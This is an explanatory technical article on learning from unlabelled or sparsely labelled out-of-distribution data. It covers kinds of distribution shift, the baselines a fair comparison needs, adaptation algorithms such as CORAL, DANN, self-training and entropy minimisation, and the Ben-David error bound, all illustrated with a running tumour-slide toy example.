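# Unlabelled inputs or a few labels: learning from out-of-distribution data during training

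## What a model can be given from a new distribution

Most machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal they show. The models work best on new examples that resemble their training examples, but developers often have to use them on examples that don't. Domain adaptation is the study of this mismatch. Much of the field deals with cases where developers already have some data from the new setting, with few or no labels.

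A laboratory might train a classifier to detect tumours in microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, using slides labelled by pathologists at some hospitals, and then want to use it at another hospital. The slides there look different because hospitals vary in their scanners, staining protocols and tissue preparation (Jiang, Dong and Wang, 2026, *DARE*). *AdaptMIL* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting loss in accuracy across five hospitals by training on one hospital's slides, testing on another's, and averaging over all the pairs. Balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) was 72.8%, compared with 82.3% for detectors trained on labelled slides from the test hospital. The gap depends on which pretrained image encoder the detectors use, and with a different encoder it was only two points.

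Developers can typically train on a large archive of unlabelled slides from the new hospital and perhaps a few dozen labelled ones. Hospitals accumulate slides in the course of ordinary work, but each label takes painstaking effort from an expert pathologist. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) reflects this difference in its version of the tumour task, which includes about 600,000 unlabelled image patches from the target hospital.

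Let $X$ be an input (a slide) and $Y$ its correct label (tumour or normal). The labelled training data come from a source distribution $P_S(X,Y)$, but the model will be used on data from a different target distribution $P_T(X,Y)$. Data from the source are called in-distribution, and data from the target are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

### Levels of access

Developers who have no data from the target can train only on source data, perhaps with methods that exploit differences among several source hospitals. Researchers call this domain generalisation. With input-only access, developers can also train on target inputs without their labels, which is usually called unsupervised domain adaptation. With label access, they can train on target inputs together with their correct labels, usually for a small sample. If every target input has a label, the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning.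 *GeSS* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared no access, input-only access and a few labels on the same scientific data sets.

The names for these settings vary. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009) uses "fully supervised" for a large labelled source set plus a small labelled target set, and "semi-supervised" for the case where the target data have no labels. Most people now call the second case unsupervised. In few-shot learning, *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an N-way-K-shot problem as one with N classes and K labelled target examples of each, so five tumour slides and five normal ones make a 2-way-5-shot problem.

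Labelled inputs are at least as useful as the same inputs without labels, since developers can always ignore the labels. In practice, though, the quantities of labelled and unlabelled data differ enormously. A hospital may be choosing between 600,000 unlabelled patches and ten labelled slides, and the definitions of the levels don't determine which is more useful. Many hospitals have both kinds of data and can use them together.

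### Whose inputs, and when

The term "unlabelled data" is ambiguous, which matters a lot when reading experiments. The unlabelled slides might come from the target hospital, or from other hospitals that are neither the source of the labels nor the target. Sagawa and colleagues call such other places extra domains. In their wildlife task, the extra data are unlabelled images from 3,215 camera traps, none of which are used in the test.

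Target inputs show what the target hospital's stain looks like. Extra-domain inputs show how much stains vary between hospitals, which may help a model ignore stain in general, but the target's stain could still be unlike any in the collection. An experiment with extra-domain inputs therefore tests a different claim from one with target inputs, even if the training algorithm is identical. *FRIEREN* (Shen, 2025) studies the extra-domain case with street scenes. The model starts from a labelled source set and then trains on unlabelled images held by separate participants, whose images may differ in weather or lighting. It is tested on a domain that need not match any participant's, so it has no guaranteed access to the target, however many unlabelled images it trains on.

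Methods also differ in when the model adapts. A developer can collect target slides and retrain the classifier before deploying it, or the model can adjust itself during use as each new slide arrives, which researchers call test-time adaptation. Li and colleagues distinguish this from source-free adaptation, where developers have the whole unlabelled target set at once and start from a trained source model, without the source data. A model that adapts to a stream has to classify early slides before it has seen later ones. Training before deployment avoids this constraint and allows a cleaner test. Vardi and colleagues, for instance, adapt on some of the target hospital's slides and measure accuracy on held-out slides from the same hospital.

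Developers also use unlabelled OOD inputs to train detectors that reject unfamiliar inputs, so the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. A detector can succeed at this without the classifier getting any better at predicting the labels of those inputs.

### Four kinds of shift

How much any of this can help depends on what has changed between source and target. A joint distribution factors in two ways,

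$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y),$$

and the standard kinds of shift each describe a change in one of the factors.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P_S(X)\neq P_T(X)$ | $P_S(Y\mid X)=P_T(Y\mid X)$ | A model predicts from the temperature whether a park will be crowded. It learned in spring and now runs in summer. Hot days are commoner, but a day of 28 degrees fills the park just as often. |
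| Label shift | $P_S(Y)\neq P_T(Y)$ | $P_S(X\mid Y)=P_T(X\mid Y)$ | More of a clinic's patients have flu in January than in July. The symptoms of flu are the same in both months. |
| Concept shift | $P_S(Y\mid X)\neq P_T(Y\mid X)$ | Possibly $P(X)$ | A headline about "football" belongs under one sport in Leeds and another in Dallas. |
| Conditional shift | $P_S(X\mid Y)\neq P_T(X\mid Y)$ | $P_S(Y)=P_T(Y)$ | A machine sorts apples from pears by camera. The mix of fruit is unchanged, but the factory has installed yellow lamps. |

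The rows are not mutually exclusive. Yellow lamps change how apples and pears look, which is conditional shift, but a photograph of an apple still shows an apple, so it may also be covariate shift. Label shift usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$ even when the definitions of the labels stay the same. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever and 20% of other patients do. If one patient in ten has flu in July, a patient with a fever has flu with probability $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or about 31%. If half the patients have flu in January, that probability rises to 80%. A model that learned the July probability will be badly calibrated in January.

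Real targets tend to combine these shifts. In *HASD* (2025), another study of adaptation between hospitals, Liu and colleagues describe a patient cohort in which the centres differ in both image appearance and how common each label is. The tumour-detection slides that Vardi and colleagues selected also differ in both ways. Large metastases appear in 12 of 70 slides at one hospital and 26 of 87 at another. A method that corrects only for the stain would leave this difference in proportions, and one that assumes equal proportions could make the model worse.

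### The models a comparison needs

Suppose a new method reaches 80% on the target. We can judge that result only by comparing it with what other training would have achieved, and four reference models provide most of the information needed for that comparison.

The source-only baseline is a model trained by ordinary supervised learning on source data alone. Papers often label it ERM, for empirical risk minimisation, because training minimises the average error on the labelled examples. Without this baseline, readers will credit the target data with accuracy that came from the source labels, and will miss the cases, which are not rare, where adaptation makes the model worse. For example, when Vardi and colleagues applied a standard adaptation objective directly to tumour detection, with an encoder called H0-mini, balanced accuracy fell from 81.2% to 70.3%.

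The baseline also has to match the method in everything except the use of target data. The adaptation method that Vardi and colleagues propose trains in two stages, and on a lung-cancer task it raised balanced accuracy from 79.8% to 85.8%. When they kept the two stages but removed the part that uses target inputs, balanced accuracy was 81.4%. So roughly a quarter of the improvement came from the training schedule, not the target hospital's slides. Few papers include this check, and a source-only figure copied from earlier work can't substitute for it.

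When some target labels are available, the comparison needs a target-only model, trained on just those labels. Without one, gains that came from the target labels alone may be credited to the source data. In one of Daumé's experiments, the task was to tag words with their parts of speech in biomedical abstracts, with more than eighty times as much source text (from the *Wall Street Journal*) as target text. The source-only model had an error rate of 12.0%, and training on both sets together reduced it to 5.4%. The target-only model had an error rate of 4.2%, so adding the source text made the results worse, because it outweighed the much smaller target set.

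*Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that, if an adversary chooses the domains, labelled target data help only when there are enough of them to learn from the target alone. This is a worst-case result. With ordinary data, fewer labels are often enough to help, as Daumé's other tasks show.

One of those tasks also shows why a comparison needs a model trained on source and target labels pooled together. Daumé had proposed a method that gives the learner separate general, source-specific and target-specific copies of every feature. On one section of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, the error rates for splitting sentences into phrases were as follows:

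| Training | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Target labels only | 6.59% |
| Source labels only | 3.57% |
| Source and target labels pooled | 3.14% |
| Daumé's method | 4.89% |

On these tasks, Daumé's method clearly beats the target-only model, but it loses to pooling and even to ignoring the target labels. It came out best on most of the other tasks. Daumé suspects that it fails where source and target are so alike that a lot of source data beats a little target data. Because pooling is so simple, a method for using a few labels should have to beat it before anybody adopts the method.

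The fully labelled reference is the same model trained with correct labels on all the data that the other methods see unlabelled. It indicates roughly how much those methods could gain from the data. If a method scores 80%, a reference score of 81% leaves very little room for better algorithms to improve on it with those data, while a score of 95% means that most of the benefit of the labels has yet to be gained. Without the reference, one can't tell a weak method from a hard target. Accuracy on held-out source data is a poor substitute, since the target may be intrinsically harder or easier than the source. The reference is often missing because somebody would have to label all the data. Sagawa and colleagues could train it on some of their data sets and report none for the tumour task.

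### The recovered share

The two ends of the scale combine into one number. If $A$ is accuracy on the target,

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{source-only}}}{A_{\text{fully labelled}}-A_{\text{source-only}}}.$$

Suppose the source-only baseline classifies 70% of the target hospital's slides correctly and the fully labelled reference classifies 90% correctly. A method that uses the unlabelled slides and reaches 82% has a recovered share of $(82-70)/(90-70)=0.6$, or 60%. A method that reaches only 66% has a recovered share of −20%. Using error rates instead of accuracies gives the same share, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

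Measures of this sort go back at least to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). Ganin and colleagues trained a digit classifier on synthetic images and adapted it to unlabelled photographs of house numbers. They report closing almost 80% of the gap between a model trained only on the synthetic images and one trained on labelled target data. They call the latter an upper bound on adaptation when target data are abundant and the shift is considerable.

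Later uses of the idea do not always meet the condition. Vardi and colleagues report that their method recovers more than 80% of the gap on the lung-cancer task with two of their three encoders (with H0-mini and the same adaptation objective, the figure works out at 47%). The model at the top of their scale is trained only on labelled slides from the target hospital, so it lacks the source labels that the adapted model has. It has relatively many target labels, but no hospital in the tumour-detection set contributed more than 89 slides. On tumour detection with H0-mini, it scored 84.9%, while the adapted model scored 89.3% without any target labels. The adapted model therefore recovered 217% of the gap, which shows that the reference model was not an upper limit on performance.

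The share is unreliable when the gap between the source-only baseline and the reference is small. If they are two points apart, a one-point fluctuation in the method's score between training runs moves the share by fifty percentage points. The gap can also vanish or reverse. When Vardi and colleagues ranked kidney-cancer patients by their risk of death, one encoder had a source-only score of 0.635 and a target-only score of 0.619, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Their adapted model scored 0.649, better than both, but the formula gives it a share of about −90%. The share is meaningful only when reported with the raw scores and a statement of exactly which labels the reference model had.

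## Algorithms that learn from unlabelled target inputs

Most algorithms for input-only access train on labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs together. They minimise a sum of two terms,

$$L=L_{\text{source}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{target}}.$$

$L_{\text{source}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the source labels. $L_{\text{target}}$ depends on the target inputs but not on their labels, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The algorithms differ mainly in $L_{\text{target}}$. Without target labels, each algorithm relies on an assumption about how the target relates to the source, and can make the model worse when that assumption is false.

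A toy problem helps compare these assumptions. Suppose software reduces each patch of lymph-node tissue to one number, the darkness of its stain. At the source hospital, the mean reading is −1 for normal patches and +1 for tumour patches. Readings in each class are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, and the two classes are equally common. The classifier puts its boundary at 0, midway between the class means, and labels patches above it as tumour. It misclassifies 2.3% of source patches.

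The target hospital's scanner adds 1.5 to every reading, so the class means there are 0.5 and 2.5. With the old boundary at 0, 84% of normal patches fall above it, along with nearly all the tumour patches, and the error rate is 42%. A developer with target labels could apply the midpoint rule again, which would move the boundary to 1.5 and bring the error back to 2.3%. Without labels, the developer has the readings but doesn't know which ones come from tumour patches.

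### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes some source examples count more than others, so that the weighted source set resembles the target. Under covariate shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in both places, which gives

$$P_T(x,y)=P_T(x)\,P(y\mid x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,P_S(x,y).$$

The average loss of a model $h$ on the target therefore equals a weighted average of its losses on the source:

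$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(h(X),Y)]=\mathbb{E}_S[w(X)\,\ell(h(X),Y)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

The weight $w(x)$ doesn't depend on labels, so a developer can estimate it by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, with equal numbers of each. If that classifier gives an input a probability $d(x)$ of coming from the target, the weight is $d(x)/(1-d(x))$. A source patch with a probability of 0.75 therefore gets a weight of 3. The developer then trains the model on the weighted source examples.

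Weighting needs source examples wherever there are target inputs, and having only a few is nearly as bad as having none. In the toy problem, a source reading of 2.5 gets a weight of about 90 and a reading of −1 gets about 1/90, so a few unusually dark source patches would dominate the training. The toy problem also violates the covariate-shift assumption, which is worse. At the source hospital, 98% of patches with a reading of 0.5 are tumour, while at the target hospital nearly all such patches are normal. Weighting gives more influence to source patches near 0.5, most of which have the wrong label for the target.

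Under label shift, the weight $w(y)=P_T(y)/P_S(y)$ depends on the class instead. We can estimate the target class proportions from unlabelled inputs if the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before. At the clinic, 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a fever. If half of January's patients have a fever, the share $p$ with flu satisfies $0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.5$, so $p=0.5$. In July the share was 10%, so each July flu case gets a weight of 5 and each other case a weight of about 0.56.

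### Feature alignment: CORAL

Feature alignment changes how the model represents inputs, whereas weighting can only reuse the source inputs as they are. A neural-network classifier consists of a featuriser, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into a prediction. $L_{\text{target}}$ penalises differences between the distributions of source and target features. If the two distributions match, and the target features of each class match the source features of the same class, a head trained on source labels will also work on the target.

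*Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) proposed a simple method called CORAL, short for correlation alignment. It aligns the covariance matrices of the source and target features, $C_S$ and $C_T$, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. CORAL multiplies the source features by $C_S^{-1/2}C_T^{1/2}$, which removes the source's correlations and then imposes the target's. The developer trains a classifier on the transformed source features and applies it to the target.

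*Deep CORAL* (2016) made this a loss for training the featuriser itself. As *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives it,

$$L_{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. At each step, the training program takes a batch of source inputs and a batch of target inputs, computes the two covariance matrices, and adjusts the featuriser to reduce the penalty along with the source error.

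The implementation that Sagawa and colleagues tested also penalises the difference between the mean features, $\lVert\mu_S-\mu_T\rVert^2$. In the toy problem, only that term has an effect, because the overall variance of the readings is 1.25 at both hospitals and the covariance penalty is already zero. (The original method assumes features with a mean of zero, and centring each hospital's readings separately would have the same effect as the extra term.) Matching the overall means, 0 and 1.5, moves the boundary to 1.5 and cuts the error from 42% to 2.3%, the same error that target labels would have achieved.

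But suppose 80% of the target patches are tumour. The overall target mean is then $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times2.5=2.1$, and alignment puts the boundary there. This boundary misses 21% of the tumour patches, for an overall error of 17.0%. The unadapted boundary at 0 has an error of 16.8%, because it misclassifies only normal patches, which are the minority. Matching the means corrects for the scanner, but it also treats the shift in the mean from the extra tumours as if the scanner had caused it.

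CORAL is also limited to second-order statistics and may not preserve higher-order structure, as a later chapter on the method, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), points out. For example, two tight clusters can have the same mean and variance as one broad hump, and no penalty on means and covariances can distinguish them.

### Feature alignment: DANN

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the fixed statistics with a learned test. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* adds a domain classifier, which receives the features and predicts whether an input came from the source or the target. The featuriser trains to make that prediction fail. With $n$ source inputs and $n'$ target inputs, the objective is

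$$E=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\mathcal{L}_y^i-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\mathcal{L}_d^i+\frac1{n'}\sum_{i\in T}\mathcal{L}_d^i\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the loss on source labels and $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the domain classifier's loss. The featuriser and the head minimise $E$, while the domain classifier maximises it. So each training step pushes the featuriser in two directions, towards features that help predict the source labels and away from features that give away an input's origin.

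Standard training software minimises a single loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a gradient reversal layer that lets such software train the featuriser and the domain classifier against each other. The layer sits between the two and passes the features forward unchanged, but reverses the sign of the training signal (the gradient) on its way back. The same update that improves the domain classifier therefore makes the features less useful to it.

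We can measure how far this has succeeded by training a new classifier to tell source features from target features. If its error rate on held-out examples is $\epsilon$, the quantity $2(1-2\epsilon)$ is 2 when the classifier makes no mistakes and 0 when it does no better than a coin toss.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* demonstrates the method on two interlocking crescents, one per class, with 150 points each. The target is a fresh, unlabelled sample of the same crescents, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source points accurately but misclassified some of the rotated ones, whereas DANN classified both sets perfectly. The ordinary network also had a domain classifier trained on the same target points, so the only difference was that DANN passed the reversed gradient from this classifier to the features.

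The method assumes that some classifier does well on both distributions, and that matching the distributions also matches the classes. The loss does not enforce the second assumption. In the balanced toy problem, subtracting 1.5 from the target readings matches them to the source, but flipping them around 1.5 before subtracting would match just as well and give almost every patch the wrong label. When the class proportions differ between source and target, a perfect match has to put some patches in the wrong class.

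### Self-training

Self-training leaves the distributions alone and has the model label the target inputs itself. It treats these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. The target loss is

$$L_{\text{target}}=\frac1n\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{1}\{\text{confidence}(x_i)\ge\tau\}\;\ell\big(h(A(x_i)),\tilde y_i\big),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the pseudo-label and $n$ now counts the target inputs. $A$ is an augmentation, a random change to the input such as a rotation that should leave its correct label the same. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the model's confidence reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so inputs with less confident predictions contribute nothing.

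The simplest version has no threshold or augmentation. In the balanced toy problem, the source boundary at 0 splits the target readings into a pseudo-normal group with a mean of −0.26 and a pseudo-tumour group with a mean of 1.65. Moving the boundary to the midpoint of these means, 0.69, reduces the error from 42% to 17%. Repeating the procedure moves the boundary to 1.17, where the error is 5%, and then to 1.41, where it is 2.4%.

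| Training | Boundary, 50% tumour | Error, 50% tumour | Boundary, 80% tumour | Error, 80% tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0 | 42.1% | 0 | 16.8% |
| Align overall means | 1.5 | 2.3% | 2.1 | 17.0% |
| One round of pseudo-labels | 0.69 | 17.4% | 0.96 | 3.7% |
| Midpoint rule with target labels | 1.5 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 2.3% |

Which method does better depends on the proportions of the classes, and the developer may have no way of knowing them.

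Pseudo-labels also work here in large part because of the midpoint rule. A classifier that could put its boundary anywhere would leave it at 0, since that boundary already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly.

A confidence threshold doesn't solve this, and in the toy problem it makes the pseudo-labels worse. A well-calibrated source model assigns a tumour probability of $1/(1+e^{-8x})$ to a reading $x$, so a threshold of 95% discards readings within about 0.37 of the boundary. The threshold keeps 60% of normal target patches with the wrong label and 4% with the right one, which raises the share of wrong labels among normal patches from 84% to 94%. Thresholds help only if the source model's most confident predictions on the target are mostly right.

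So practical methods need another source of information, usually augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues describe three algorithms that differ in where they apply augmentation and how often they update the pseudo-labels.

**Pseudo-Label** uses the current model to make new pseudo-labels for every batch. Its weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 40% of training, because early predictions are often wrong. The original algorithm had no augmentation, so Sagawa and colleagues added strong augmentation to make the comparison with the other methods fairer. They also added a confidence threshold.

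**FixMatch** creates two versions of each target image. The weak version is at most flipped left to right, and the model's prediction on it becomes the pseudo-label. The strong version also gets two random operations, such as a change of colour or a rotation, and a blanked-out region. The model trains to predict the pseudo-label from the strong version. Since the strong version is harder to classify, the model can't reduce the loss just by repeating its current predictions. The weight $\lambda$ stays constant, because few predictions pass the confidence threshold early on and more pass as the model becomes more confident.

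**Noisy Student** updates its pseudo-labels much less often. A teacher model trains fully on the source labels, then labels all the target inputs. A student model trains on both sets with strong augmentation and dropout, which randomly switches off half of its final features at each step. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. Sagawa and colleagues ran two rounds, with no confidence threshold and equal weight on the source and target losses. Because the pseudo-labels are fixed within a round, a few bad updates can't immediately corrupt the labels the student learns from.

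FixMatch and Noisy Student assume that augmentation preserves the label. This is plausible for the tumour slides, where changing the colours also imitates the differences in staining between hospitals. But when a model draws boxes around heads of wheat, shifting the photograph also shifts the correct boxes, and augmentation techniques for molecules are not well developed. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ran Noisy Student without augmentation on the wheat and molecule tasks, and didn't run FixMatch on either.

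### Self-supervised pre-training

Self-supervised methods give the model a task whose answers are already in the inputs. Developers first train the featuriser on this task with unlabelled target inputs, then attach a new head and fine-tune the whole model on labelled source data. They minimise the target loss before the source loss instead of adding the two together.

SwAV does this for images. It creates several randomly altered views of an image, by cropping, blurring and recolouring it, and assigns each view to a set of learned cluster centres. The model must predict the assignment of one view from the features of another. For two views $a$ and $b$, the loss is

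$$L=-\sum_k q_k(b)\log p_k(a)-\sum_k q_k(a)\log p_k(b),$$

where $p_k(a)$ is the predicted probability of cluster $k$ from view $a$ and $q_k(a)$ is that view's assignment. A model could drive this loss down by putting every image in one cluster, so SwAV spreads the assignments evenly across clusters within each batch. Sagawa and colleagues generally used about ten times as many clusters as there were classes.

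For text, the usual task is masked language modelling, in which the model fills in missing words. From "The ___ is the currency ___ the UK", it should recover "pound" and "of". The loss is

$$L=-\sum_{i\in M}\log P(x_i\mid \tilde x),$$

where $M$ is the set of selected words or word fragments, $x_i$ is the original at position $i$, and $\tilde x$ is the altered text. Sagawa and colleagues selected 15% of the fragments at random. They hid 80% of these behind a blank, replaced 10% with random fragments and left 10% unchanged.

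These methods assume that features useful for the artificial task are also useful for the real one, and that they mean the same thing in both distributions. In the toy problem, pre-training might reveal that the target readings form two clusters, but not which one is tumour. The source labels provide that information during fine-tuning, and it carries over to the target only if the featuriser has placed the target's tumour cluster near the source's.

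The design makes comparison easy because the baseline can follow the same steps without the extra pre-training. But the pre-training takes a lot of computation. SwAV took Sagawa and colleagues about three days on four graphics processors for each data set, while the alignment and self-training methods took less than a day on one.

### Entropy minimisation at test time

All the methods so far adapt the model before anyone uses it. Test-time methods adapt it while it works through new inputs, and Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, name entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling as typical objectives for this. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For a prediction that gives class $k$ probability $p_k$,

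$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

With two classes, entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.33 for 90–10, and zero for complete certainty. The best-known method, Tent (short for test entropy), needs neither source data nor target labels. It works on networks with normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each feature, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. Tent recomputes the means and standard deviations from each batch of target inputs, then adjusts the scales and shifts to reduce the average entropy of the predictions. All other parameters stay fixed.

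Recomputing the means has much the same effect as CORAL's matching of means. In the balanced toy problem, it moves the boundary directly to 1.5, but it is also sensitive to class proportions. If a batch contains only tumour patches, its mean is 2.5, and the model labels half of them normal.

The entropy step pushes the boundary towards places where readings are sparse, since readings near the boundary have high entropy. This assumes that a gap separates the classes and that the boundary starts where it will move into that gap. When 80% of the patches are tumour, the recomputed means put the boundary at 2.1. There are more readings just above it than just below it, so reducing the entropy moves it down towards the gap around 1.5, which is an improvement. But entropy minimisation alone, starting from the source boundary at 0, would move it the wrong way. The normal patches cluster around 0.5,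 so the boundary would move left and the error would rise from 16.8% towards 20%, the error when the model labels every patch tumour.

Zero entropy is always available to a model that gives every input the same label with complete confidence. Many methods guard against this by also rewarding variety across the batch. They maximise

$$H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i}H(p_i),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over $n$ inputs. This is an estimate of the mutual information between the inputs and the predicted labels. It is highest when each prediction is certain and the batch as a whole uses all the classes equally, which again favours equal proportions whether or not the target has them.

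### Pseudo-labels from vision-language models

Ordinary self-training uses pseudo-labels from a model trained on the source data, so it can reinforce that model's systematic errors. Methods from 2025 and 2026 often also use predictions from a second model, a vision-language model that has learned to relate images to text. The usual choice is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

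Dong and colleagues describe how CLIP classifies images without any labelled examples from the task. The developer inserts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP turns each phrase $c$ into a vector $t_c$. It turns the image into a vector $f_x$ as well, and the probability of class $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(f_x,t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_c\exp(\cos(f_x,t_c)/\tau)}.$$

Here $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the closest match. Classification depends heavily on the class names. Dong and colleagues cite work that improved species classification by replacing scientific names with common English ones.

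CLIP and the source model will sometimes disagree. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *COSMO*, point out that training the target model to follow CLIP can overwrite correct decisions that it had learned from the source labels. Their method combines the two for each image, with more weight on whichever prediction is more decisive. If there are $K$ classes and model $m$ makes prediction $p_m$, the weights and the combined prediction $q$ are

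$$w_m\propto\log K-H(p_m),\qquad q_k\propto\prod_m p_{m,k}^{\,w_m},$$

with the weights scaled to sum to 1. Suppose the only classes are bus and tram. The source model gives bus 90%, and CLIP gives it 30%. The source model gets a weight of about 0.82, and the combined prediction is 84% bus.

During training, COSMO recomputes this combination from the current target model and from a CLIP whose text prompts are also adapting. It limits how far the result can move from the original combination on images where the two models give a relatively clear prediction, and allows more movement on the others. Both models then train towards the combined prediction, with a further term that rewards variety across the batch. Only the target model is used after training. Li and colleagues note that low entropy is not a calibrated estimate of correctness. In the toy problem, for example, the source model is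 most confident about many of the patches it gets wrong.

The results of such methods are weaker evidence for the value of unlabelled target inputs than they might seem. On Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles, the source model in COSMO's comparison averaged 59.3% accuracy, and COSMO reached 86.4% with one version of CLIP. The same version of CLIP scored 79.1% without adaptation. Using CLIP without training on any target images would therefore have given almost three-quarters of the improvement over the source model. These methods should be compared with the unadapted vision-language model as well as the source model.

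*Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses agreement between two outside models, CLIP and BLIP. BLIP is designed for writing captions and has no classification head, so the method first trains a stand-in classifier on pseudo-labels from BLIP. When CLIP and the stand-in predict the same class, that class becomes the pseudo-label. When their predictions differ, the target model is trained towards confident and varied predictions, with the classes that either model has predicted in the batch as candidates.

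Agreement between the two models is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. An earlier training stage could make their mistakes more alike, because it pulls both models towards the target model's predictions. Lee and colleagues therefore penalise any dependence that remains between the two models after accounting for the target model's prediction, so that they don't become copies of each other.

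Some recent methods use large pre-trained models that can't assign classes. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) labels every pixel of street scenes, starting from labelled computer-generated images. A teacher model supplies pseudo-labels, and a model called SAM outlines objects without classifying them. If the teacher's most confident pixels within an outline all have the same class, every pixel inside gets that class. Otherwise the pixels keep their original labels. This extends training to pixels that a confidence threshold would have excluded, but the classes still come from the teacher, so a confident mistake can spread across a whole object.

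## Theory: what inputs determine and what a label adds

In the balanced toy problem, readings at the target hospital fall into two equal clusters, centred on 0.5 and 2.5. The unlabelled readings alone don't determine which cluster is tumour. Tumour patches were darker at the source hospital, which suggests that the darker cluster is tumour here too. But the target hospital might use a stain that darkens normal tissue more than tumours, in which case the darker cluster would be the normal patches and the unlabelled readings would look the same.

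So the developer's data fit two possible worlds. In the ordinary world dark means tumour, and in the reversed world dark means normal. The source data and target inputs are identical in both, so a method that uses nothing else produces the same classifier in both. Each label that classifier gives a target patch is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and average 50%, however good the algorithm is and however many unlabelled patches it has.

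One label is usually enough to identify the world. If a pathologist labels a patch with a reading above 1.5 as tumour, the developer can conclude that this is the ordinary world. The conclusion is wrong only if that patch lies on the unusual side of 1.5 for its class, as 2.3% of patches do. A developer who chooses between the worlds this way misclassifies about 4.5% of patches on average.

One label is enough here because only two worlds are possible. If the slides contained ten kinds of tissue and the stain could reverse each kind independently, there would be 1,024 possible worlds. A labelled patch would settle the question only for its own kind of tissue, so the developer would need ten labels, one for each kind. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, note that if the shift can be arbitrary, a few target labels are generally not enough, even with unlimited source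 data and unlimited target inputs.

Equal odds of the ordinary and reversed worlds are unrealistic for real stains. A developer who is 99% sure of the ordinary world can expect an error of about 3% without any labels. But that confidence comes from knowing about stains, and no number of unlabelled patches could have supplied it. Any guarantee for input-only training must assume something that rules out worlds like the reversed one.

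### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known guarantee in domain adaptation is an upper limit on target error that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow, every classifier $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal H$ satisfies

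$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda^*.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are error rates on the source and the target. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

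To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with $h^*$ or where $h^*$ is wrong, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most the disagreement on the target plus $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$. The disagreement on the target is at most the disagreement on the source plus half the divergence. Wherever $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the source, one of them is wrong, so that disagreement is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

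A developer can estimate the source error from source labels and the divergence from unlabelled inputs. But $\lambda^*$ includes an error rate on the target, and estimating that takes target labels. In the toy problem, let $\mathcal H$ contain every classifier with a single boundary, and let $h$ be the source model with its boundary at 0:

| | Ordinary world | Reversed world |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.02 | 0.02 |
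| Half the divergence | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| $\lambda^*$ | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Upper limit on target error | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Actual target error | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The two terms that the developer can measure are the same in both worlds. The bound is also loose, allowing an error of 77% where the actual error is 42%. In the reversed world it exceeds 100%, so it does not rule out any error rate.

### Aligned features with total error

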